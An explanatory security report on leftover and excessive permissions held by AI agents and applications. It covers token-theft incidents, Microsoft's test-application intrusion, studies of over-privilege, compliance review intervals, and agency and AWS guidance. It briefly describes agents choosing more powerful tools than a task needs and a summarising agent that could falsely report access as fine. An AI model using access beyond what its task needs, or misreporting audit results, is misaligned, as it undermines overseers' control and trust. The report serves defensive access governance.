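Borecraft warns that setting an application to "blocked" in Google's console does not cancel the tokens it already has, and that the administrator must also revoke the application's access for each affected user. If there is any sign of theft, the company must then replace the passwords and keys that the token could have exposed. Vercel similarly warned its customers that deleting a Vercel project does not disable the keys stored in it, so they should replace those keys first.

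### Tokens stolen while still in use

Many Drift customers wanted the connection that the attacker exploited. Dynatrace, for example, disabled it during the incident and later reported that Salesforce had re-enabled it. A careful reviewer in July 2025 would have asked the sales team whether it needed Drift and kept the grant when the team said yes. That decision would have been right on the evidence, but a stolen token would still have worked.

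More frequent reviews would have made little difference. Foulger, of the security company Darktrace, describes an intrusion on 18 August in which the attacker logged in through Drift, queried support cases, started a bulk export and requested deletion of the export job, all within a minute. Darktrace's software suggested disabling the account, but the customer had set the software to wait for a person to confirm.

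The reviewer can still limit what an attacker could reach with such a token. A chat agent that passes on sales enquiries may not need to read support cases, and a company can delete passwords and keys from old cases. Dynatrace did not use Salesforce for support cases, so the attacker found none there.

After that, the outcome depends on how quickly someone notices the theft and revokes the token. Toast, a restaurant software company, discovered on 26 August that an attacker had been in its Salesforce records between 12 and 15 August. By then Salesloft and Salesforce had already revoked all customers' tokens at once. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* proposes common standards that would let applications alert one another to a compromised account and cancel a stolen token everywhere. Okta sells identity software and would benefit from such standards, but they would address a real delay. But they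 would not have helped Vercel in March, because Context.ai had detected the intrusion without realising that the intruder had taken its users' tokens. It learned that in April, partly from Vercel.

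## Microsoft's old test application, and why development access survives into production

SpyCloud's leftover token came from a product it had stopped buying, but an organisation's own development work also leaves access behind when a team gives a prototype broad permissions and nobody removes them after the test ends or the prototype becomes a product. The best-documented case is Microsoft's, which did not involve an AI agent. In January 2024, the company disclosed that attackers had read the e-mail of some of its senior leaders after entering through an old test account and an old test application. The US and UK governments attribute the group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

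### From a test account to executives' mailboxes

According to Microsoft's first disclosure (2024), the attack began in late November 2023 and Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes the steps of the attack, which began in a test tenant, a separate directory of accounts and applications that Microsoft had kept for non-production work.

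1. The attackers tried a few common passwords on a limited number of accounts and got into one in the test tenant. It had no multifactor authentication, so a password was enough.
2. They found and took over an old test OAuth application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. They created more OAuth applications of their own, and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment.
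4. They used the test application to grant their applications `full_access_as_app`, a role that allows access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service.
5. They signed in through those applications and copied e-mails and attachments.

The attackers reached a very small percentage of corporate accounts, including those of people on the senior leadership, security and legal teams. At first they were looking for what Microsoft knew about them. In January, Microsoft had no evidence that they had reached source code. In March, it said they had used information from the stolen e-mail to get into some source code repositories and internal systems, in a statement that the blogger Dissent (2024) reproduced in *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard*.

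In step 4, the test application's most dangerous ability was giving other applications mailbox access, which it may not have had itself. If an inventory recorded only whether the application could read mail, the correct entry might have been "no". The power to assign roles therefore needs its own entry, and a reviewer should treat it as equal to the strongest role the application can assign.

Microsoft did not explain in its two January posts when a team built the application, why it needed corporate access, or whether anyone still used it. The case shows that test access can outlast its purpose and do serious harm, but not why this access survived. Microsoft wrote that its current policies would enforce multifactor authentication if the same team set up the tenant today. Multifactor authentication would probably have stopped the password attack, but the application's access would have been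 just as broad.

### A token extended to 2051

There is a better record of how access persisted in a smaller incident at Microsoft. In July 2020, the company's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub with a download link containing a shared access signature (SAS) token, which gives anyone who has the link access to files in Azure storage. Wiz, the security company that found the exposure, reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the token gave full control of the whole storage account. Anyone with the link could read, overwrite or delete files there, including 38 terabytes of private data. Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the data included backups of two former employees' computers, but found no exposed customer data.

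The token originally expired on 5 October 2021. The next day, someone extended it to 6 October 2051. Neither company has explained why, but the download link had presumably stopped working, and the extension restored it for 30 years. Someone had to decide what to do when the token expired, but nothing required that person to check whether the access was too broad.

Microsoft's scanner found the link, but the company wrongly dismissed the result as a false positive. An administrator inspecting the storage account would have seen it marked private. Wiz explains that a user's browser creates the type of token in the link by signing it with the account's key, so Azure keeps no list of these tokens. An inventory would have included this one only if the researcher had recorded it or someone had acted on the scan. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled the token two days later.

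### How much access goes unused

The most widely repeated figures on permission use come from Microsoft, which based them on customers of its permission-management product. Its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* drew on more than 500 risk assessments and found that identities used 1% of the permissions granted to them. For workload identities, which belong to programs rather than people, the share was under 5%. The *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* put the 2023 shares at 2% for all identities and 3% for workload identities.

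These percentages are hard to interpret. The 2024 report counts 51,000 permissions "granted" to identities, but in a forum post about the same report Microsoft describes them as permissions that "can be granted", which sounds like a catalogue of everything the cloud platforms offer. More than half of the identities could perform any action on any resource. An administrator with all 51,000 permissions who used 500 of them would be using about 1%, even if the job required all 500. So the low figures mostly reflect how many identities hold unlimited roles, which is a serious problem in itself. They are little help in estimating how many permissions were once necessary but no longer are.

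Studies of AI tools are newer and mostly count the kinds of access that exist. Many examine servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) analysed the code of 2,562 MCP applications and classed 613 as a risk to files. Risks to the operating system and the network were far more common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers and found that 29% relied on static tokens or API keys and about 30% on OAuth. A static key typically works until someone replaces it, so these servers make standing access easy to create. But neither count measures how much of the access is unnecessary.

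### Broad grants that get work moving

When a prototype stops with a "permission denied" error, the developer can work out which permission is missing or grant a role that includes nearly everything. Granting the broad role is quicker and also prevents later permission errors.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub. A coding assistant connected with an older type of access token can use about 40 tools in every repository its user can open, and 16 of those tools can write. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access. Someone who doesn't want to create a token for each task could reasonably choose the broad one.

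The largest study of the problem looked at GitHub workflows, files of automated steps that GitHub runs when, for example, a developer changes the code. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories, found through activity recorded between 2019 and July 2021. It reported that 99.8% of the workflows were over-privileged.

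This finding shows that developers almost never changed a generous default, but it does not show that they chose broad access to get past an obstacle. By default, GitHub gave each workflow a token that could write to the repository. Developers could restrict the token with a `permissions` field, but only 900 workflows had one, and 62% of those set it to read-only. The researchers counted the rest as over-privileged without testing whether each one needed to write. Their method also favoured workflows that act on their own repositories, some of which do need write access.

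*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compares the permissions granted to about 790 serverless applications, small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand, with the permissions they needed. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, while an analysis tool called PrivLess determined that the applications required 1,896. Much of the gap comes from wildcards, entries such as "every operation on this service", because a single one can expand into hundreds of permissions. The gap was much smaller for the median application, which had nine permissions and needed one.

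The two studies found that broad grants are common in real applications and measured the excess. Developers may make them to save time, as Saltzer suggested in 1973, but neither study involved asking developers for their reasons.

### Copied settings and shared identities

At release, a team may copy the prototype's roles and configuration files to production. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) provides some evidence that people copy agent settings. It reports an exact-duplicate rate of 10.1% across 10,008 public repositories with agent configuration files, after adjusting for forks (copies made with GitHub's own copying function). But the study found only 31 genuine declarations of permissions, so it provides little evidence about whether copied files spread excessive access. It also measured copying between repositories, not from test to production.

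Installation instructions can spread excess permissions too. If they tell users to connect a reporting tool with an administrator's database account, everyone who follows them gives the tool more access than it needs. *MAP* (2026) calls it "documented over-provisioning" when an MCP server's instructions request more privilege than its code needs. It also demonstrates that a server meant only for reports can issue a command outside that role, and the database will carry it out because the account allows it.

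*MAP* notes that the mismatch is especially likely when several services share an account, because the account then needs every permission that any of them requires. If test and production share one identity, removing the permissions used for testing means changing the identity that serves customers.

The Microsoft intrusion shows the danger of a test identity that can reach live systems, and PocketOS's agent was working in staging when it found a token that could delete production data. These cases don't establish how often test and production share an identity. *Permissions on the Loose* provides the closest measurement. In applications with one policy for all their functions, about 74% of the granted permissions were unnecessary, compared with 41% where each function had its own policy. But only 52 applications had separate policies throughout, and their developers may have been more careful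 in general. Applications that combined a shared policy with separate ones had the most excess, at 88%. Sharing is therefore a plausible cause of excess permissions, but the evidence supports it only partially.

### "Always allow"

Coding agents commonly ask before they run a command, and the user can often approve it once or permanently. Permanent approval means the user isn't asked again. After a few months, the agent may have dozens of these approvals, each granted for a task that ended long ago.

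Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. These users may have stopped reading the prompts, but most of the requests may also have been harmless. The figure does not separate one-time approvals from permanent ones.

Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, searched 3,171 public repositories for risky coding-agent settings. They found broad permission to run commands in 2.5% of complete setups, and broad advance approval of tools for skills in 3.8%. These rates are far below the 99.8% for GitHub workflows, largely because Kapner and colleagues counted explicit broad grants, while the earlier study counted missing restrictions. They also saw only published settings, and an individual's own approvals often stay on that person's computer.

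None of these studies followed the same agent's approvals from month to month, so it is plausible but not established that permissions accumulate over time. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, asserts without data that servers request more access as they gain features and never give it up when features are removed. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* also warns, without data, that agent roles accumulate permissions.

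There is better evidence that agents use excess access when they have it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents with 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool was enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases.

### Owners who leave

Microsoft's *Design Identity Governance Access Controls for Agents* warns that sponsors, the named people accountable for an agent's purpose and access, leave without handing over that responsibility. Their successors may not know the agent exists, or may not feel entitled to switch it off.

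According to Microsoft's 2024 report, leftover access is a worse problem for programs than for people because an employee's departure has a date in the personnel records, which can trigger the removal of accounts, while a program may gradually stop running with no such date. The share of workload identities with no activity for 90 days fell from 80% in 2022 to 40% in 2023, an improvement Microsoft credits to its own product.

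But inactivity is a poor measure of missing owners, because an identity can run every night without an owner, or only at the end of the year with a very attentive one. Neither Microsoft nor Wiz reported whether the researcher who created the token in the storage incident had left. Departed owners are a plausible cause of stale permissions, but how many they explain is unknown.

### The costs of removing and keeping access

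Leaving a permission in place can be safer for an administrator than removing it, even when removal would be better for the company. Removing it may break something the same afternoon, and everyone will know who did it. An incident caused by leaving it may never happen, or may happen after she has changed jobs.

In February 2023, for example, GitHub (2023) made the workflow token read-only by default for new organisations and for new repositories in personal accounts, but left the settings of existing ones alone. OnMSFT, a news site about Microsoft, reports that switching to read-only could break older workflows that rely on write access, although many workflows do not need it. GitHub started with new users because it could protect them without breaking anything.

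The old workflows changed slowly. Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, compared the same 18,938 workflows in December 2022 and September 2024. The share with no stated permissions fell from 84.7% to 74.9%, which means about one in nine of the workflows without such a statement gained one in 21 months. The rest kept their repository's default, which for projects of that age was normally write access unless an owner had changed it. All the workflows came from active projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and neglected projects have probably done worse.

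Microsoft acknowledged the same trade-off after the 2024 intrusion. It promised to apply its current security standards to old systems "even when these changes might cause disruption to existing business processes". Fear of disruption had presumably delayed some of that work.

The storage token shows that the fear can be justified. To disable one token of that type, Microsoft had to replace the account's key, which also disables every other token signed with that key. According to Wiz's timeline, the researchers' GitHub page got a new link 13 days after the old one stopped working, so the public download was probably broken until then.

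The best-supported cause is that removing a permission and keeping it carry unequal risks, because companies have described this trade-off and acted on it. No one has measured how often removing a permission breaks something. If it rarely does, administrators are being too cautious.

### A check at release

Development access is easiest to remove before the first customer depends on the agent. The release check below rebuilds the agent's access from nothing, so the team doesn't have to prove that each old permission is unnecessary.

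1. Search for everything the development version holds or can reach, including keys in files, as in the search described for PocketOS.
2. Create a new identity for production, with no permissions.
3. Run the agent's normal tasks under this identity in a copy of the production system. Each refusal reveals a missing permission. Add the narrowest one that works, and record the reason and the owner in the inventory.
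4. Try actions that should fail, such as deleting a file, opening another department's folder or assigning a role. Successful tasks cannot reveal excessive access.
5. Release the agent under the new identity and disable the old one. Delete the old identity after any monthly jobs have had time to run. Until then, the team can quickly reverse a mistake.

For the agent that saves a weekly sales summary, the result might look like this:

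| Access during development | What production needs | Action at release |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator role for the whole cloud subscription | Writing files to one storage container | Assign a custom role for that container, without deletion |
| A developer's database key in a settings file | Reading the sales table | Create a read-only account and revoke the key |
| Permanent approval for all shell commands | Nothing | Leave the setting out of the release |
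| A link with full control of test storage | Nothing | Replace the storage account's key |

If Microsoft's test application was never released, as its name suggests, a check that runs only at release would have missed it. Every test environment therefore also needs a closing date, when someone applies steps 1 and 5 to whatever the team has abandoned. The storage token needed a different measure because the researchers had a good reason to publish their models. Wiz recommends keeping files shared with outsiders in a separate storage account, so that a mistake in the link exposes only those files.

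### Does the check slow delivery?

The process takes time, mostly in step 3, and none of the studies above measured how much. There are often few permissions to justify. The serverless applications needed 2.4 each on average, although an agent with varied tasks will probably need more. Software can do part of the work, as PrivLess did for those applications. The team can match the effort to the damage an agent could do. Reviewing an agent that only reads public documents might take ten minutes. For one that can delete data, send payments or assign roles, the team should complete every step.

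Skipping the check before release mostly postpones the work until it is harder. A missing permission that would have caused a failed test may instead interrupt a customer's order, and other systems may have come to depend on the old identity without anyone noticing.

The more serious problem is that a rehearsal cannot cover everything an agent will do, so the agent will sometimes lack a permission it legitimately needs. Someone must be able to approve the missing permission quickly, ideally within the hour. Otherwise developers will learn to request broad access in advance, which the check was meant to prevent.

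When a release can't wait, the team can launch with broader access under the new identity and record a date for narrowing it. A second person should approve any extension, and the organisation should limit its length, perhaps to 30 days. The AI researchers' storage token also had an end date, but one person was able to extend it by 30 years.

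## What security rules and official guidance require, and how often

Security rules require organisations to review access if they handle payment cards, run a bank in the European Union or sell cloud services to the US government. Most of these rules set a maximum time between reviews. The rules were written for employees' accounts and ordinary service accounts, which programs use. They usually cover AI agents too, but how often an organisation must review an agent's access can depend on whether the agent has its own identity.

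### Payment cards: six months for people, a chosen interval for programs

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, binds organisations that store, process or transmit card data, from shops to payment processors. It also covers systems with unrestricted connectivity to those that hold the data. An agent that only drafts marketing e-mails can therefore come under the standard if it runs on a machine with unrestricted access to the payment database.

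The current version of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* is 4.0.1 (2024). The council began work on a successor in June 2026, when its *Request for Comments* invited comments on this version and ideas about AI. It had announced no new version by 10 November, when Malone's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Understanding PCI DSS Third-Party Service Providers* (2026) introduced a supplement on outside suppliers.

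PCI DSS Requirement 7.2.4 covers user accounts, including suppliers' accounts and staff accounts for cloud services. At least once every six months, the organisation must check that each account's access still suits the holder's job and correct any that doesn't. Management must then acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. Six months means 180 to 184 days, or a fixed day in every sixth month, according to WithPCI's *Description of Timeframes Used in PCI DSS Requirements*, which reposts the standard's table.

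Requirements 7.2.5 and 7.2.5.1 cover "application and system accounts", the standard's term for service accounts. The first limits them to the least privileges the application needs to work. The second requires the same kind of review as for people, but the organisation decides how often to do it. All three requirements were optional good practice until 31 March 2025 and are now mandatory.

An agent with its own identity most naturally counts as a service account, so a company may review it less often than a trainee cashier's user account. This is odd because the council writes that service accounts pose "more inherent security risk than user accounts", since they often run with elevated access. The rule is probably flexible because service accounts vary so much. For example, a backup program that has done one job for eight years doesn't need the same review schedule as an agent that gained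 two tools last week.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, a guidance document, confirms that an AI system in scope for the PCI standard must meet the same requirements as any other system. The council also advises organisations to give each AI system its own credentials, which they can track and revoke, and to hold one person responsible for its actions.

In one of the principles, the council advises against letting AI systems give management-level approvals, because they cannot accept responsibility. An agent could collect the evidence for an access review and suggest removals, but a human manager would still have to acknowledge the result. The manager also needs to check some of the evidence directly, because an agent that summarises access records could keep reporting that everything is fine when it isn't. The council describes this failure as a worst case for an AI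 system that summarises security logs.

### How a risk analysis sets the interval

To choose an interval for service accounts, the organisation has to write a "targeted risk analysis", which deals with a single activity whose frequency the standard leaves open. Requirement 12.3.1 lists what the document must contain. Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads customers' messages and issues refunds. The shop's analysis might go as follows:

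1. **Assets to protect:** the payment records that the agent can read, and the money it can refund.
2. **Threats:** a customer's message that tricks the agent into refunding the wrong person, or a thief who uses the agent's credential. A permission left over from an abandoned feature would make either one worse.
3. **Factors that affect likelihood or harm:** the agent reads text from strangers all day, and the developers add a tool about once a month. The council's own examples include exposure to untrusted networks and high staff turnover.
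4. **Chosen frequency, with the justification:** monthly, because the agent's tools change about that often. If each review finds and removes every stale permission, none will last longer than about 31 days. With six-monthly reviews, one could last 184.
5. **Review of the analysis:** at least every 12 months, with an update if the answers have changed.

The same shop could reasonably choose a longer interval for its backup program. The PCI Security Standards Council's guidance on these analyses, *PCI DSS v4.x* (2023), recommends reviewing service accounts at least every six months, but a shop that adopts this interval still has to write the analysis. The standard sets no maximum interval, so a shop could review yearly if it can justify doing so.

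It is unclear how strongly an assessor will challenge the justification for a review frequency. The council says the assessor's role is to make sure that the analysis contains every required element, including the reasons for the frequency, so a weak argument for a yearly review might pass. But the standard's definition of "periodically" also requires the organisation to demonstrate that its frequency is appropriate for the activity to be effective, which gives an assessor grounds to object.

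A company cannot use this type of risk analysis to lengthen an interval that the standard fixes. To review employees' accounts only once a year, it would have to design a different control that meets the same objective, then test and document it. If a documented technical or business constraint prevents six-monthly reviews, the company can instead use a compensating control.

The council does not explain why it chose six months. Its advice on how often to change service accounts' passwords suggests that such figures are partly a matter of judgement. Organisations also use a risk analysis to set that interval, and the 2023 guidance suggests changing the passwords at least every three months. In the standard itself, best practice is to combine passwords of at least 15 characters with changes at least once a year.

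### Banks, government suppliers and a voluntary standard

DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment institutions and most other financial firms. The detailed rules are in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774. Article 21 requires firms to review and update access rights whenever changes are necessary, and at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. Some smaller firms follow simplified rules. Article 21 refers to user accounts and "generic" accounts (those not tied to one person) and does not mention AI agents. But Article 20, on identity management, requires firms to uniquely identify both the people and the systems that access their information, so it is hard to argue that an agent with its own identity falls outside the rules.

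US federal agencies use SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control AC-2 requires an organisation to review its accounts, and NIST lists service accounts among the account types. Control AC-6(7) requires the organisation to review the privileges assigned to particular roles or classes of users and remove any that are no longer needed. NIST lets each organisation set the interval for both reviews.

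FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, sets the values that the catalogue leaves open for suppliers, based on how much harm a breach of the service could do. In its Revision 5 baselines, a moderate-impact service must review accounts with privileged access every quarter and other accounts every year. A high-impact service must review privileged accounts every month and other accounts every six months. For AC-6(7), FedRAMP requires a review at least once a year for all users with privileges. FedRAMP has been reworking its authorisation process since 2025, so a supplier should confirm which values apply to its own assessment.

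The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation, publishes voluntary controls that many companies adopt or accept in contracts. Safeguard 5.5 in version 8.1 is the only rule in this group that specifically covers an inventory of service accounts. It requires a review at least every quarter to confirm that each active account is authorised.

| Rule | Who is bound | Are machine accounts covered? | Longest interval | What the organisation must record |
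|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 7.2.4 | Organisations that handle card data | No, only user accounts, including suppliers' | Six months | Review results and management's acknowledgement |
| PCI DSS 7.2.5.1 | The same | Yes | Set by risk analysis; the council suggests six months | The same, plus the risk analysis |
| DORA, Article 21 of Regulation 2024/1774 | Most EU financial firms | Generic accounts by name; systems through Article 20 | One year, or six months for critical or important functions | An access policy with account procedures; identity assignments under Article 20 |
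| NIST AC-2 with FedRAMP's values | Cloud suppliers to US agencies | Yes, service accounts | Moderate impact: quarterly if privileged, otherwise yearly. High impact: monthly or six-monthly | Authorised users, roles and access rights for each account |
| NIST AC-6(7) with FedRAMP's values | Suppliers of moderate- and high-impact services | If the account counts as a user with privileges | One year | Evidence of the review and of any changes |
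| CIS Safeguard 5.5 | Organisations that adopt it | Yes, specifically | Quarterly | Owner's department, purpose and review date |

How often an account must be reviewed depends on how the rule classifies it. NIST defines a privileged user as someone authorised to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not perform. Issuing refunds is not a security function, so under FedRAMP's moderate values the shop's refund agent could go a year between account reviews, even if it can pay out thousands of dollars an hour. DORA bases the interval on the importance of the system, so the same agent at a payment firm would probably need a review every six months. An organisation that wants to review agents more often when they could do more damage has to do its own classification, based on the actions each agent can take.

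If several rules apply, the simplest course is to review each agent at the shortest interval any of them requires. A moderate-impact cloud supplier that also handles card data would review a privileged agent every quarter. It would still have to write the PCI DSS risk analysis, which must give reasons for the interval even when another rule sets it.

### What an entry has to contain

Together, these rules require much of a permission inventory, but none requires a full one. CIS asks for an account's purpose and owning department, but not for a list of what the account can do. NIST's AC-2 puts more emphasis on access. It requires the organisation to specify each account's users, group and role memberships, and access rights, and to assign account managers.

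PCI DSS also requires proof that access was approved. Under requirement 7.2.3, an assessor compares user IDs and their privileges with documented approvals to check that an authorized person approved them. The assessor also examines the documented results of past reviews. If a person can log in directly to a service account, requirement 8.6.1 calls for a documented business reason and management's explicit approval. It also limits such use to the time needed for an exceptional circumstance.

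An entry for the agent that saves a weekly sales summary could satisfy all of this with a few lines:

- **Account and purpose:** sales-summary agent, saves one report a week
- **Owner:** sales operations department, with the head of department as the named person
- **Access:** write files to one storage container
- **Approval:** name of the approver, date and reason
- **Last review:** date, decision, and the manager who acknowledged it
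- **Next review:** date, with a link to the risk analysis if PCI DSS applies

The entry would still leave out the actions the agent can take, such as overwriting old financial records, and any credentials it could find on its own machine. None of the rules requires an organisation to record either, so it can pass an assessment without them.

### The six agencies' guidance on AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* deals directly with AI agents. Six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote it, and CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on 1 May 2026. The guidance has no legal force of its own. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access.

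They illustrate the danger with an invented procurement agent, which approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To reduce friction, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contract files, and checks its permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments without triggering alerts. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent appears to have taken the actions.

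The scenario cannot show how often this happens, but it is useful for testing the agencies' recommendations. One is to keep a trusted registry of agents, link each identity to its authorised roles, and periodically reconcile the registry with the agents actually running. Suppose the registry lists agents A, B and C, while A, B and D are running. C may have been retired, in which case someone should remove its access. D is not in the registry, and the agencies recommend denying access to any unregistered agent or key.

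Reconciliation would have caught nothing in the procurement scenario if the agent was properly registered. Comparing the two lists shows which agents exist, but not whether they have more access than they need.

The agencies also recommend logging changes to identities and privileges, and auditing regularly for drift, impersonation or misconfiguration. These measures would reveal, for example, that a read-only agent had later received write access. But the procurement agent's access was too broad from the first day, and the scenario mentions no later change, so a log of privilege changes might have been empty. An auditor could still have noticed the problem if they treated excessive access as a misconfiguration and checked all current permissions as well as recent changes.

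After the procurement agent was deployed, someone needed to ask whether it had to edit contracts in order to approve purchases. The agencies' advice to limit every agent to the minimum access for its task implies that question, but they don't say who should ask it again, and they describe the timing only as "periodically" or "regularly". They may have left the interval open deliberately, since they advise organisations to manage AI within their existing security frameworks. In practice, the interval would have to come from a rule such as PCI DSS or from the organisation itself.

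The agencies also advise deploying agents in phases, increasing their access and autonomy as operators learn how they behave. Each increase is a natural time to review the permissions an agent already has, even without a fixed review schedule. The agencies advise letting agents delegate authority only with approval, an expiry time and a record of the chain of grants. If an organisation's agents pass work to one another, its inventory should record who granted what authority to whom, and until when.

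In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent receives broad access at start-up and keeps relying on authorisation decisions stored at that time. The agencies are concerned that an attacker could exploit such a stored decision. The same design could also leave a permission usable after a reviewer removes it in the console, until the agent restarts or checks again. The reviewer should therefore confirm that the agent's next attempt to use the removed permission fails.

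### NIST's overlays for AI agents

An overlay is a version of NIST's control catalogue adapted to one kind of system. It can select controls, change their wording, add explanations and fill in blanks such as a review frequency. An overlay for AI agents could therefore supply the review interval that the six agencies left open, at least as a recommendation. NIST proposed overlays for several kinds of AI in August 2025, and its *COSAiS Use Cases* describes separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents that work together.

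Neither has reached a public draft on the project's page. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), updated on 20 October, still lists both as proposed use cases. NIST renamed the page that day because an executive order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Older documents use the previous name, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, so a search may need both names.

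The most detailed text available there is an outline for a different overlay, on predictive AI uses such as forecasting machine failures. In it, NIST (2026) planned five volumes, with the one on agents last. The first two were due as public drafts by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, but the October page has only the January outline. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

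The outline's draft text on least privilege covers "non-human identities", including AI agents, and suggests using unique identities instead of sharing one across several services. NIST also expects that people, and the programs acting for them, will need different permissions over a system's life. That is a good reason to repeat reviews, but the outline only adds explanation to the least-privilege control and does not propose how often to review permissions.

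NIST is more specific about vulnerability scanning. The outline suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. Access reviews could sensibly follow the same pattern. A new model may use an existing permission in a way the previous model never did, so a model change is a reason to review access again even if nobody has changed the agent's permissions.

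Organisations that use the catalogue don't need to wait for the agent volume, because the planned overlays assume that they have already put NIST's moderate set of controls in place, which includes AC-2 and AC-6(7). The overlays will also be optional for most users, who NIST said may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them.

### Agents that borrow a user's access

The rules work best for an agent with its own permanent identity, because the agent appears in a list of accounts and a reviewer can check whether its access still suits its function. An agent that acts through an employee's account may not appear in that list.

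PCI DSS 7.2.4 requires a review every six months of whether each account's access fits its holder's job. A finance director needs payroll access, so her account passes. If an agent that schedules her meetings can also use the account, it can reach the payroll too, but the reviewer has no clear reason to check whether it should. NIST's wording suits this case better because it defines a user to include a process acting on behalf of a person. An organisation could list such agents as a separate class of users under AC-6(7) and review their privileges separately from those of the people they serve.

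Both the payment council and the six agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, which would bring more agents under the rules for service accounts. But an agent that relies only on its own permissions has the confused deputy problem, where someone with fewer permissions can use the agent to do things they aren't allowed to do. Microsoft's tokens for "attended" agents avoid this problem and still let a reviewer see the agent.

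Most of the rules are written in terms of accounts, while the incidents in earlier sections involved tokens and grants. PocketOS's token belonged to the founder's own Railway account. A reviewer looking at that account would have seen a founder with full access to his company's systems, which is reasonable, and an inventory of service accounts might not have included the token. Vercel's connection to Context.ai was an approval attached to an employee's account. These companies may not have been subject to any of the rules, but a company that was could have had the same gap.

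PCI DSS partly closes this gap. The requirement covers accounts "and related access privileges", and the council explains that a review is also a chance to make sure third parties no longer have access they don't need. A reviewer who checked those privileges could have found SpyCloud's leftover Drift token, which someone working only from a list of account names might have missed. It is safer to read the requirement as covering every token and OAuth grant as part of the account it works through, and to list each one in that account's entry.

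### Agents that exist for minutes

Some systems create an agent for one task and delete it afterwards. Suppose a company creates 200 such agents a day, each with its own identity, and each lasts ten minutes. On average, between one and two would exist at any moment, but the company would create 36,800 in the 184 days between two six-monthly reviews. A reviewer who exports the list of live accounts on the review date would see almost none of the access that these agents used.

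Access that lasts only ten minutes still needs review. The six agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, which makes a stolen credential much less useful to a thief. But all 36,800 agents get their permissions from the same template. If the template includes permission to delete files and no task requires it, every new agent receives that permission again, so the company has in effect granted standing access.

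The reviewer should examine whatever creates the agents: the template, the rule that decides which permissions a task receives, and the identity of the program that issues the credentials. That program is often permanent and may be able to grant more access than any single agent holds. She can then sample finished agents from the logs and compare the permissions they received with those their tasks needed.

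The agencies' registry needs a similar adjustment for short-lived agents. If a person has to add each agent by hand, agents that run for ten minutes will finish before anyone has registered them, or the company will stop enforcing registration. The program that creates an agent can register it automatically with an expiry time, but only if someone has approved the agent's template. Reconciliation then has to cover the agents that have run since the last check, because comparing the registry only with agents still running would miss nearly all of them.

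This approach fits the wording of PCI DSS requirement 7.2.5.1 reasonably well. In its risk analysis, an organisation bound by the standard can name the template as the thing under review, set a review interval, and require an extra review before any agent starts under a changed template. The PCI council's AI principles do not address agents that last only minutes, so the organisation should agree this interpretation with its assessor before the assessment begins.

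## Amazon's guidance: finding unused permissions in activity logs

Security rules set deadlines for access reviews, but reviewers also have to determine whether an agent still needs each permission. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, recommends starting with what the agent has done. AWS logs many of the operations that programs carry out on its cloud, so software can compare the logs with an agent's permissions and list those the agent hasn't used. The recommendation appears in AWS's Agentic AI Lens, a collection of recommended practices for building and running agents.

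### Automated checks and human review

AWS recommends four activities that run side by side:

1. IAM Access Analyzer, a tool in AWS's permission system, continuously examines the roles of all agents in the organisation and reports access that is unused or too broad.
2. AWS Config, a tool that monitors settings, detects changes to an agent's policies, the documents that list what a role may do. The security team gets an alert almost immediately if a change breaks a rule, for example by adding administrator rights.
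3. Every week, the team works through the analyzer's findings, starting with the most severe, and turns them into change tickets.
4. At intervals that depend on the agent's risk, a person compares the findings with the activity logs, decides what to remove and signs off the review.

The alerts and the analysis detect different problems. If a developer gives a read-only agent administrator rights, an alert can reach the security team within hours. But no alert goes out when a permission falls out of use, because nobody has edited the policy. The only sign is a lack of activity, which takes weeks or months to become noticeable.

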